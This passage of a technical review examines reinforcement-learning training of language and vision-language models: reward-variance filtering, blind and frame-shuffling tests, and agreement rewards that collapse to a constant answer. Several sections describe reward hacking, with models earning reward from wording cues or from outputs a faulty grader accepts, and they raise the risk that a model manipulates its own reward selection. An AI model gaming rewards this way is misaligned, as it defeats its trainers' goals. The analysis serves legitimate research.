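Wang and colleagues describe the KL penalty as input-agnostic, meaning that it acts on every prompt regardless of content. The penalty does not depend on the reward, but it pulls the model towards what the reference model would write after the same prompt. If the reference model's output varies with the prompt, the penalty helps to preserve that variation.

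The paper's appendix proves a version of this. If the trained model stays within a small KL divergence ε of the reference model on every prompt, their input dependence can differ only by an amount that goes to zero with ε. This bound is far too loose to give useful numbers for long texts, but the account requires the opposite effect. The training curves also count against the account. Input dependence stayed stable in runs that used a KL penalty or entropy regularisation as the intervention, but fell sharply in the baseline.

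Some evidence points the other way. In *RAGEN*, removing the KL penalty raised success and lengthened the stable phase of training. The penalty may have been eroding useful reasoning, or the model may simply have needed to move further from its starting point to solve the tasks.

### Changing the reward signal directly

The best evidence for the first part of the account comes from a Sokoban experiment. At each step, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by the spread of their rewards and divided them into quarters. They trained four models, each on only one quarter.

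| Quarter used for training | Spread of rewards | Task success | Measure of input dependence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

(The paper labels the second column as variance, but the values look like standard deviations. A single success among 16 attempts would already give a variance of about 8.)

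Input dependence fell steadily from the top quarter to the bottom, but success did not, although the paper describes both as doing so. Success was 0.3 points higher in the lowest quarter than in the third, a difference well within chance, since a success rate of 11% measured on 512 puzzles typically varies by about 1.4 points. The top two quarters are also too close to separate. The gap of about 9 points between the upper and lower halves is hard to attribute to sampling error in the test, but with one run per quarter, the experiment did not measure differences between training runs.

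Even a clear gap has more than one explanation. The agent sometimes solves the puzzles with a large spread, while the rest are nearly always too hard or too easy. Training on the large-spread puzzles may simply teach the agent more about Sokoban, with input-dependent reasoning as a by-product.

A second experiment added randomness to Frozen Lake, from 0% to 100%. As randomness increased, success fell, conditional entropy rose and input dependence declined steadily. This fits the account, because randomness makes the rewards of good and bad plans harder to tell apart. But it also makes the map less useful. If 100% means that every move is random, the agent's choices have no effect, and ignoring the map is no longer a fault. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent failed to learn to use the map or had less reason to use it.

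### Filtering by reward variance

The proposed remedy trains only on prompts whose attempts earned clearly different rewards. In each iteration, the filter works as follows:

1. Compute the reward variance for each prompt.
2. Rank the prompts from the highest variance to the lowest.
3. Keep prompts from the top of the list until they account for a set share of the total, usually 90%.
4. Update the model on those prompts alone.

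If eight prompts have values of 5.6, 4.8, 3.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 14.0 and the target is 12.6. The first three add up to 13.4, so the filter keeps those three prompts. A rule that kept 90% of prompts would keep seven, including two with no variance. On Sokoban, the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

The table gives the highest success rate that Qwen2.5-3B reached during training, without and with the filter.

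| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

Wang and colleagues make 40 such comparisons, including those with other models. Filtering raised success in 30, made no difference in 2 and lowered it in 8, mostly by about a point or less. These results are good but less uniform than their plain-language summary for ICML suggests, which says that this kind of selection consistently prevents collapse and improves performance. The largest gains came from a model that handles images as well as text, which went from 16.0% to 69.5% on Frozen Lake with text input and from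 19.5% to 79.0% with images. The comparisons use peak scores, so a collapse after the peak would not lower a run's score.

Filtering helped GRPO more than Dr. GRPO, which fits amplified noise better than regularisation as the main cause. Dr. GRPO doesn't amplify small reward differences, so the original limit on the task gradient applies to it. If regularisation were the main problem, filtering should clearly help Dr. GRPO, yet its gain over the four tasks averaged 0.75 points, compared with 2.35 for GRPO. The difference comes entirely from Sokoban, where Dr. GRPO lost 0.4 points and GRPO gained 9.0, so it could be due to chance.

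#### When filtering fails

The largest loss in the table, 3 points on Frozen Lake, occurred under GRPO. With 32 prompts and 8 attempts at each, the loss was 5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute it to prompts that were too similar in reward variance for the filter to separate useful prompts from useless ones. They measure this similarity by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was 0.33 in the failed case, against 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban cases where filtering helped. It takes little computation to calculate from one batch, but three cases are too few to establish it as a predictor.

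Rewards can also differ for reasons unrelated to the skill being trained. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) applies a similar filter while training a model to convert documents into structured data. Its rewards can vary only because some attempts produce invalid files, so the project also measures the variance among valid attempts alone. *RAGEN-2* subtracts 0.1 points for badly formatted output, so under GRPO a group of failed attempts could look informative when only the formatting differs.

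Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reward variance is a poor guide when rewards are rare or noisy, and that the share the filter keeps needs tuning for each task. Strict filtering may narrow what the agent explores, and a capable model might learn to vary its rewards artificially to influence the selection. They also note that signal and regularisation may interact over many updates instead of staying separate. They tested only single agents.

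#### How large the gain is

The improvement varies between experiments on the same puzzle and model, from 8 to about 20 percentage points. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in the main comparison, from 15.6% to 23.6% in a test of batch shapes, and from 17% to 38% in a comparison of filters.

The batch-shape test kept the total at 128 attempts and varied how many prompts shared them. The results suggest that part of the gain comes from fixing an awkward set-up.

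| Prompts × attempts per prompt | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | Not possible |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% |

An unfiltered agent that tried 128 different puzzles once each did exactly as well as a filtered agent that tried 8 puzzles 16 times each. With 32 puzzles, filtering added only 3.2 points. But filtering shortened training steps by 26% to 41% in every setup where it was possible.

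#### Results that fit badly

In the comparison of filters, success and input dependence often didn't rise together, although they should if filtering works by preserving input dependence. A run counts as collapsed here if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

| Groups kept | Success | Retrieval accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | Yes |
| Top 90% of total reward variance | 38% | 0.84 | No |
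| Variance at least 20% of the largest | 45% | 0.36 | No |
| Half with the highest variance | 44% | 0.89 | No |
| Half with the lowest variance | 29% | 0.47 | No |
| Chosen by length of text | 16% | 0.91 | Yes |

The most successful filter had lower retrieval accuracy than no filter, while selection by length gave the highest accuracy and the lowest success. Retrieval accuracy was measured at the step where each run's success peaked, so it may miss later changes. The agent trained on the half of the groups with the lowest variance did better than one trained on everything and didn't collapse. This result is the hardest to explain, because those groups contain the least signal and should have done more harm than good.

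Another experiment kept all eight prompts but only the half of the attempts at each with the highest and lowest rewards. This increases the contrast within every group without changing the mix of prompts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the measure of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering out whole prompts instead raised success to 23.6% and input dependence to 1.80. Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing a contrast within prompts that have little natural variation amplifies noise. That could explain why input dependence fell, but not why success also rose. Either the reasoning text wasn't driving the actions, as the earlier Sokoban agents without reasoning would suggest, or the measure doesn't capture some of the dependence that matters.

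### A rival explanation and later tests

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trace a related instability to groups with mixed outcomes. They trained agents on WebShop and on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format, then surged, subsided and surged again.

Their explanation starts from the similarity of an agent's attempts. Correct and incorrect attempts at the same task often share most of their text, and the network represents them in much the same way. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely can then make the successful ones less likely too. If cⱼ measures how closely the gradient of attempt j aligns with those of the whole group, the average log-probability of the group changes in proportion to

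Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ.

With one success (advantage +1, alignment 0.4) and one failure (advantage −1, alignment 0.7), the products of advantage and alignment sum to −0.3, so the group as a whole becomes less likely. Probability moves to other texts and entropy rises. The attempts then vary more, which reduces the interference until the policy settles again.

This mechanism needs unequal rewards, because equal rewards make every advantage zero, and the sum is then zero too. It therefore operates in the groups that a reward-variance filter keeps. The study mainly measured entropy, but one finding directly concerns the use of observations. During the surges, agents more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the web page. Li and colleagues added a term to the training objective to separate the representations of correct and incorrect attempts. Success on WebShop rose by about 3 points for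 a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a Llama model that had collapsed to 0% reached 79.7%. Both mechanisms could operate in the same agent, and nobody has yet compared the two remedies on a measure of input dependence.

Later tests of filtering suggest smaller benefits. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tests a filter that predicts which prompts will give mixed outcomes, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In 24 of the runs, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 9.7 percentage points. Across all 36 random seeds, it improved the score by an average of 0.0084 (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0126), and the score was higher in 27 of them. Choosing prompts at random from the same candidates gave no improvement, so the gain came from how the filter selected them. The many repetitions make this better evidence than *RAGEN-2* provides that selecting for mixed outcomes helps,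 but the effect was tiny in this setting.

Removing the groups with identical rewards also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep reasoning from the input on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used this kind of filtering while training a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that make a short program produce a given output. On problems like those in training, the model worked backwards through the program in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets, it did so in fewer than half of its answers, and otherwise guessed whole answers one after another without using the program's structure. Adding problems with only one solution to the training mix nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on harder problems.

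## Does reinforcement learning teach vision-language models to ignore the image?

A vision-language model receives an image and a written question, but it can answer from the question with little use of the image. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, a lucky guess from the wording gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image. Some papers from 2026 argue that this training makes models rely less on images, while others find that trained models use images more. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things: whether a trained model needs the image, whether it learned its skill from images, and how accurately it reads them.

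### High scores without images

Blind tests provide the most striking evidence that models ignore images. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on questions about images. They tested it on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with the real images, with plain black or white images, and with the text alone.

| Training | Real images | Black or white images | Text only |
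|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | – | – |
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

The GRPO model kept 96% of its score with blank images and 94% with no image. The DAPO model did slightly better without images than with them. Gao and colleagues conclude that training turned the models into "blind reasoners" that exploit the wording of the questions.

The table doesn't show that training caused this, because it doesn't include the untrained model's score without images. If that model had scored 41% without images, it would already have kept 95% of its score, and reinforcement learning would not have changed that share. Gao and colleagues also didn't correct these percentages for chance.

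Ye and colleagues got a very different result when they trained the same starting model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams that is also one of Gao and colleagues' six benchmarks.

| Accuracy on Geometry3K | Real images | Blank images |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO model of Gao and colleagues | 40.2% | 37.8% |
| Ye and colleagues, before training | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, after training | 48.3% | 12.5% |

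In the second experiment, the advantage of having the image grew from 15.5 to 35.8 percentage points during training, whereas one would expect it to shrink if the model had learned to ignore images. The two studies used different training questions and ways of checking answers, but neither difference explains such a large gap between their results.

One sample answer in Gao and colleagues' paper raises further doubts about their blind scores. Asked about a chart of sales figures but given a blank image, the DAPO model still lists two figures for each of four items, and all eight match the figures it reads from the real chart. Eight matches can hardly be a coincidence, though Gao and colleagues call the answer a hallucination. The model may have memorised the question in earlier training, or another language model may have introduced the figures when it condensed the answers for printing.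 Neither explanation would show that reinforcement learning had taught the model to ignore images.

### Shuffled video frames

A stronger test follows the same model through training. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. At regular intervals, Xu tested it on a separate set of five-option questions, asking each one once with the original video and once with the frames in random order. The frame-shuffling score is the share of questions that the model answers the same way both times. A model that ignores the video scores 1, and one that answers at random scores about 0.2.

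The score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for roughly the first 16 training steps, then rose to about 0.91 by step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Xu interprets the rise as the point when the model stops using its visual input.

The rise is real, but this interpretation is doubtful. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model that uses the information in each one can still answer any question that doesn't depend on frame order. The high starting score suggests that many of the questions were of this kind. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that objects in the frames can also reveal the original order.

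The score can rise simply because the model has fewer near-ties between options. Suppose it gives two options almost equal probability on half of the questions, and shuffling changes its answer only on half of those. Its score is then 0.75. If training reduces the near-ties to 18% of the questions, the score rises to 0.91, even though the model relies on the video no less than before.

A test with no frames would help to separate these explanations, and *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* includes one alongside tests with ordered and shuffled frames. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved with no visual input, which supports Xu's concern, but a 4-billion-parameter model gained an advantage from seeing the frames in order. Xu acknowledges that his results come from a single model.

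#### A penalty for unchanged answers

Xu then tried to prevent the rise by changing the reward to

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh.

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, f is 1 if it has the required format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. λ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the reward for an answer in the required format.

| Answer to the original video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
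|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and different after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, and the same after shuffling | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When λ is above 0.9, a wrong answer receives more reward than a correct one that doesn't depend on frame order. This is a perverse incentive on any question that can be answered from a single frame. The model can also get the full reward by learning to recognise shuffled videos and change its answer to them, without understanding the order of events.

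The penalty lowered the score to 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 2. Xu also reports accuracy and the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged. The remaining columns in the table follow by subtraction.

| λ | Frame-shuffling score | Accuracy | Correct, changed | Correct, unchanged | Wrong, changed | Wrong, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 4% | 78% | 5% | 13% |
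| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 14% | 47% | 19% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 17% | 38% | 35% | 10% |

Xu notes that accuracy fell less than the score did, and suggests that the penalty removed lucky guesses while leaving answers that rely on the video. The breakdown gives little support for this, because most of the added sensitivity to frame order came with wrong answers. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, wrong answers that changed with the frame order rose by 30 percentage points, while correct answers that changed rose by 13.

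#### When the penalty starts

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. He took versions of the unpenalised model from before, during and after its score rose, and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. When the penalty began before the rise, it brought the score down to 0.60. When it began during the rise, the score ended between about 0.74 and 0.78, and when it began afterwards, the score stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervening.

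The run that had the same penalty from the first step doesn't fit this conclusion well. If an early penalty prevents the rise, this run's score shouldn't have risen, but it reached about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. The fall also shows that the penalty can reverse a high score given enough time, and this run lasted 150 steps. Fifty steps may have been too few for the late penalty to work.

### More attention to the image

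Measurements inside the network support the opposite conclusion. A vision-language model converts an image into image tokens, which it processes alongside the text. Attention determines how much weight the network gives each earlier token when it computes the next one.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks that required it to choose actions based on images: Frozen Lake, Sokoban, a card game called EzPoints, and a search for objects in simulated rooms. Average attention per image token, relative to the average for all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while the figure for text tokens fell from 2.70 to 2.66.

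The shift is small, but the models also got better at answering simple questions about the images, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy rose by up to about 11 percentage points, even though training rewarded only success at the task. Supervised training on expert play did not produce this improvement.

To find out what had changed, Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract the answers to these questions from different parts of the network. Probes on the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into tokens, did no better after reinforcement learning than before. On Frozen Lake, their accuracy stayed between 66% and 69%. A probe halfway through the language model improved from 81% to 92%. Apparently, the encoder supplied much the same information as before, and the language model had become better at using it.

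Zhang and colleagues then raised the attention to image tokens in the deeper layers of the untrained model, without changing its weights. The table shows how this affected its answers.

| | Frozen Lake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Object search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| More attention to image tokens | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| More attention to text tokens | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

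Extra attention to the image improved accuracy on all four sets of questions, while extra attention to the text lowered it on three. This is better evidence than the attention measurements alone, because a network can attend to a token without the token affecting its answer. But the gains are small. Judging by the percentages, Frozen Lake and EzPoints probably contained 180 images each, so the gains amount to nine more correct answers on Frozen Lake and two on EzPoints.

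Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, also found that reinforcement learning increased attention from the reasoning text to the image tokens, mainly in the middle and later layers. The increase appeared in all three published models they examined, each of which was trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

The effect on performance was less consistent. A question counts towards the vision score only if the model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image. A second score counts questions that the model answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.

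| Model family | Vision score, before → after reinforcement learning | Image-and-description score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 |

The vision score fell in two of the three models, but that doesn't prove they used images less. If a model learns to guess an answer it used to read from the image, that question stops counting toward the score even if the model still uses the image. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests there were only about 100 questions, so changes of 5 or 6 points could also be due to chance. The second score rose in all three models, which suggests they became better at reasoning from visual information once they had it, though better reasoning of any kind would also raise this score.

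### Training without seeing

Ye and colleagues used blind training to find out how much of a model's skill came from images. They trained four versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K, with three seeds each.

| Shown during training | Gain when tested with real images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain when tested with gray canvases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 points | 100% | 1.9 points |
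| Written captions | 17.1 points | 72% | 2.4 points |
| No images | 13.7 points | 57% | 1.5 points |
| Gray canvases | 12.5 points | 52% | 1.4 points |

In a single comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases, which carry no visual information, recovered 78% of the improvement (95% interval 64% to 92%). A higher score on questions about images is therefore weak evidence that training has improved a model's visual perception.

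The last column shows that almost all of the blind-trained models' improvement vanished when the test images were blank, so these models had not learned to do without images. Training without images can still improve reasoning that a model later applies to what it sees. For example, a model can practise working out the third angle of a triangle from the other two on questions that give the angles in words. If a question shows the angles only in a diagram, the improved skill helps only if the model can see the diagram.

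The models might also have learned only to state their answers in a form the grading program could recognise. Ye and colleagues checked this using only the 497 of 601 questions where the program could already extract an answer from the untrained model. On these questions, training without images still recovered 54% of the real-image gain and training on gray canvases recovered 51%, so formatting explains little of it.

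In *SEEPHYS PRO*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in physics. They rewrote each test problem in four versions that move information step by step from the text into the image. The first version is all text, and the last is a single picture containing the diagram and the handwritten question. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on similar problems with the real images and another with black images, then tested both with the real images.

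| | All text | All image | Difference | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 points | 65% |
| Trained with real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 points | 59% |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 points | 62% |

The blind-trained model did better on both versions. Xiang and colleagues emphasise that the difference between the text and image scores more than doubled after either kind of training. But both scores rose, and the last column changed only slightly. These results show that reinforcement learning failed to close the gap, but they don't show that it made the model substantially worse at using images.

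Xiang and colleagues traced the blind gains to the text by deleting parts of it during training. Blind training still raised the model's best score on MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, by about 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was removed, but the gain was close to zero when all of it was removed. Deleting only one kind of text, such as the numbers or the formulas, usually left part of the gain, so the model was drawing on many weak clues. In mathematics, the answer options were a visible source of these clues.

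On two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, the 4-billion-parameter model did improve clearly more when it trained with real images.

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to rate image quality can become more accurate by exploiting textual cues that happen to correlate with human ratings.

### Longer training can damage image reading

Even training with real images can make a model worse at reading them. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K for 400 steps in two runs, and tested it on the geometry problems and on the counterfactual pairs where the model must give the coordinates of a named point.

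| Training step | Geometry problems, run 1 / run 2 | Coordinate pairs, run 1 / run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% / 42.8% | 47.7% / 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% / 49.6% | 45.0% / 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% / 45.3% | 40.7% / 41.3% |

At the end of training, the model solved far more geometry problems than the untrained model but fewer coordinate pairs. The losses of 4.8 and 4.2 points are larger than sampling error would readily explain, and the geometry score alone would not have revealed them.

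General overtraining may explain part of the decline, because the geometry scores also fell after step 200. These runs also trained the vision encoder and differed from the shorter ones in other ways, so they don't isolate a cause. The decline didn't occur in every case. After 100 steps with real images, the share of coordinate pairs that the 7-billion-parameter model solved rose by 3.5 points.

The models don't appear to ignore the image, since they still solved about 41% of the pairs and a model that ignored it would solve none. Ye and colleagues looked more closely at the errors of the three models they had trained on gray canvases. These models had also lost some coordinate pairs. All three missed 40 of the same questions and gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common mistake was to answer 1 when the correct answer was −1. Models trained with real images often made the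 same mistakes, so the gray canvases can't be the only cause.

### Tasks that require looking

Ye and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn from images because ordinary questions don't require looking at them. They built a set of tasks that require the image, such as giving the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. The question doesn't name the point, so the model must find it before reading its position. Without images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model got only 133 of 46,080 attempts right.

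They trained this model with ordinary GRPO on 2,880 such questions about plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20 points. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. When gray canvases replaced the test images, accuracy was zero.

Blind training did not improve performance on these tasks, in sharp contrast to the results on Geometry3K. Taken alone, this control is weaker than it looks because the blind model almost never gave a correct answer. Nearly all its attempts at a question were therefore equally wrong, which gave GRPO little training signal.

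A second control is more informative because the model could earn the reward. Ye and colleagues kept the images but added a caption to each one, from which the model could often work out the answer. By step 30, the model trained with captions was getting 97% to 99% of its training questions right, much like the one trained without them. When both were tested on images alone, the model trained with captions had improved by 12.0 points and the other by 32.3. The images and reward were the same, but the model learned far less about finding points when it could get the answers from text.

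The new tasks can be combined with ordinary training. Ye and colleagues trained the model for 30 steps on different mixtures of the two, with one run per mixture.

| Share of training tasks that require looking | Gain in finding points | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 point | 54.8% |
| One third | 27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | 33.0 points | 41.9% |

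Training on a mixture with one third of the new tasks produced most of the gain without making the model worse at ordinary questions, but the model missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought. Training only on the new tasks lowered its score on ordinary questions by 9 points.

The skill carried over to a separate test of reading coordinates, where pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On two tests in other visual formats, scores changed by at most 5.3 points. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on photographs or other natural images.

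### Training with masked images

Gao and colleagues kept the ordinary questions but changed the training objective. For each question, their method compares the model's output on the original image with its outputs on a copy with random patches hidden and a copy with added visual noise. The objective rewards the model when hiding patches changes its output and penalises it when noise does. Another term discourages the model from becoming uncertain about every answer.

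This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the six general benchmarks from 62.0% with plain GRPO to 65.2%, and its average on four medical benchmarks from 70.4% to 76.4%. Adding only the patch-hiding term achieved most of the gain, with averages of 64.0% and 74.3%.

These accuracy gains are useful, but they don't show that the model relies more on images. The objective rewards any change in output when patches are hidden, whether or not those patches mattered. Gao and colleagues also ran their blind tests only on models trained with plain GRPO and DAPO, so the tests offer no comparison with models trained using the remedy.

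### How far the findings can be reconciled

Most of the findings are compatible if the effect of training depends on how much the task requires the model to use the image. An agent on Frozen Lake or Sokoban has to look at the map to know where to move, and in those tasks reinforcement learning improved the model's use of images. Training on the coordinate plots, which also require looking, had the same effect. On ordinary mathematics and physics questions, a model can earn the reward in many other ways, such as better algebra or better guesses from the wording, and much of the improvement there did not depend on the images.

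The studies also broadly agree that training changes how the language model uses the visual information it receives. The vision encoder was frozen while the model learned to find points in plots, so the improvement must have come from the language model. The probe results of Zhang and colleagues match this.

The large difference between the two sets of blind scores on Geometry3K remains unexplained. Testing both trained models and their common starting point with the same prompts, blank images and grading program would probably show the cause. Until then, there is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model to stop using the image, though there is good evidence that it often fails to teach a model to use it.

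Of the three remedies, changing the tasks has the best support, because controls show that the model learned the new skill from the images. Xu's penalty made answers depend more on frame order, but at its highest setting it lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. A weaker penalty, applied only to questions whose answers depend on the order of events, would avoid rewarding wrong answers over right ones, but Xu did not test one.

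## What happens when the reward can be earned without reading the input?

With some reward functions, a model can ignore the input entirely, because the same output earns a high reward on every input. By contrast, a model that solves a geometry problem without looking at the diagram still has to read the question.

Let r(x,y) be the reward for output y on input x, and suppose some output y₀ earns within ε of the largest available reward on every input. A policy that always produces y₀ then averages within ε of the best possible reward, so the value of observing, as measured by this reward, is at most ε, even if the designer's real goal depends heavily on the input. For example, suppose a wiring fault gives the lamp game a third button that scores a point on either colour. An agent that always presses this button earns the maximum reward, even though the training algorithm has worked correctly.

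When learning fails, as in the collapse on Phoenix, the policy stops responding to its input and its reward falls, but when the reward can be earned without reading the input, the reward rises or stays high as the policy stops responding. In the second case the designer has to change the reward, because a better optimiser would only reach the constant output sooner. One can tell the two cases apart by scoring a constant output on varied inputs and comparing its reward with that of a responsive policy.

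The constant output only has to earn more reward than the policy currently gets by solving problems, even if that is well below the maximum. A model that solves 40% of its problems gains by switching to an output that a faulty grader accepts 70% of the time. Once every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, reward variance is zero and the rewards no longer move the policy back toward solving the problem.

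### Rewards for agreement

Reference answers are expensive to collect, so some researchers instead reward a model when its answers to the same problem match. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem many times. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave 1 point to every attempt that matched it. The table shows eight attempts at a problem whose true answer is 12.

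| Eight sampled answers | Most common answer | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 7 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 | 15 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the second row, training makes the answer 15 more likely and 12 less likely.

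*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for any one prompt, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The model would then give one answer per problem, but the answers could still differ between problems. A model that solved every problem correctly would also earn the maximum reward. Giving the same answer to every problem is therefore only one of many optimal policies, and the reward alone doesn't explain why a model would learn that one.

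Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new problems leads the model to give every problem the same answer. Settling on an answer to one problem doesn't help with the next, whereas always answering "1" guarantees agreement even on unseen problems. When they trained on 30 competition problems, the model settled on one answer for each of nearly all the problems, and its accuracy held up.

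When trained on 17,398 contest problems instead, the 7-billion-parameter model at first improved its test scores about as fast as it did with true answers, but the scores peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. As they fell, the agreement reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped. After 1,200 steps the model responded to every problem with some incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. The tokens around the answer were nearly random, so a monitor that tracked only the text's entropy would have registered high variety. A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on these problems.

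A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from imperfect rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very little data, with noisy rewards, or with rewards derived from the model's own outputs. Models with strong earlier training in the subject improved on new problems. The others quickly neared their highest training reward but generalised poorly, and their reasoning did not justify the correct answers they reached.

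#### Why agreement works at first

Early in training, rewarding agreement with the majority answer often works almost as well as rewarding the true answer, even though many of the majorities are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by how gradients from many problems add up in each batch. If the errors are specific to their problems, they point in unrelated directions, and their sum grows only as the square root of the batch size. The useful signal has a shared direction, so in large batches it grows in proportion to the batch size.

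In the first batch of Wilson and colleagues' main run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The full update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, according to a linear approximation. They also corrupted the true labels and compared the resulting updates with the correct one. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the average direction unchanged. Flipping 20% according to response length reduced the cosine with the correct update to 0.287. At 31%, the cosine was −0.129, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

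Giving the same answer to every problem is a shared error, because every problem on which "1" wins the vote pushes the model in the same direction. This would explain why agreement rewards can help for hundreds of steps and then fail abruptly. The explanation is still an inference, because Wilson and colleagues examined only the first 20 steps of training and did not analyse the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15. They did find that errors from different steps shared a slight common direction, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true reward.

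#### Preventing the collapse

The remedies differ in whether they remove the incentive to give a constant answer. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as labels and kept them fixed throughout training, so a constant answer earned a reward only on problems that happened to have that label. This made training stable and gave similar test accuracy. Fixed labels may have a drawback, however. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the correct update. The two findings don't directly conflict, because the second concerns the direction of updates rather than accuracy after a full run.

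Training on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse over three passes through the data. A constant answer is still optimal on these problems, but the model's answers quickly reached about 90% agreement, so it had little to gain by switching to one. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse. They also stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labelled set containing 1% of the data, which preserves the best model but doesn't change the incentive.

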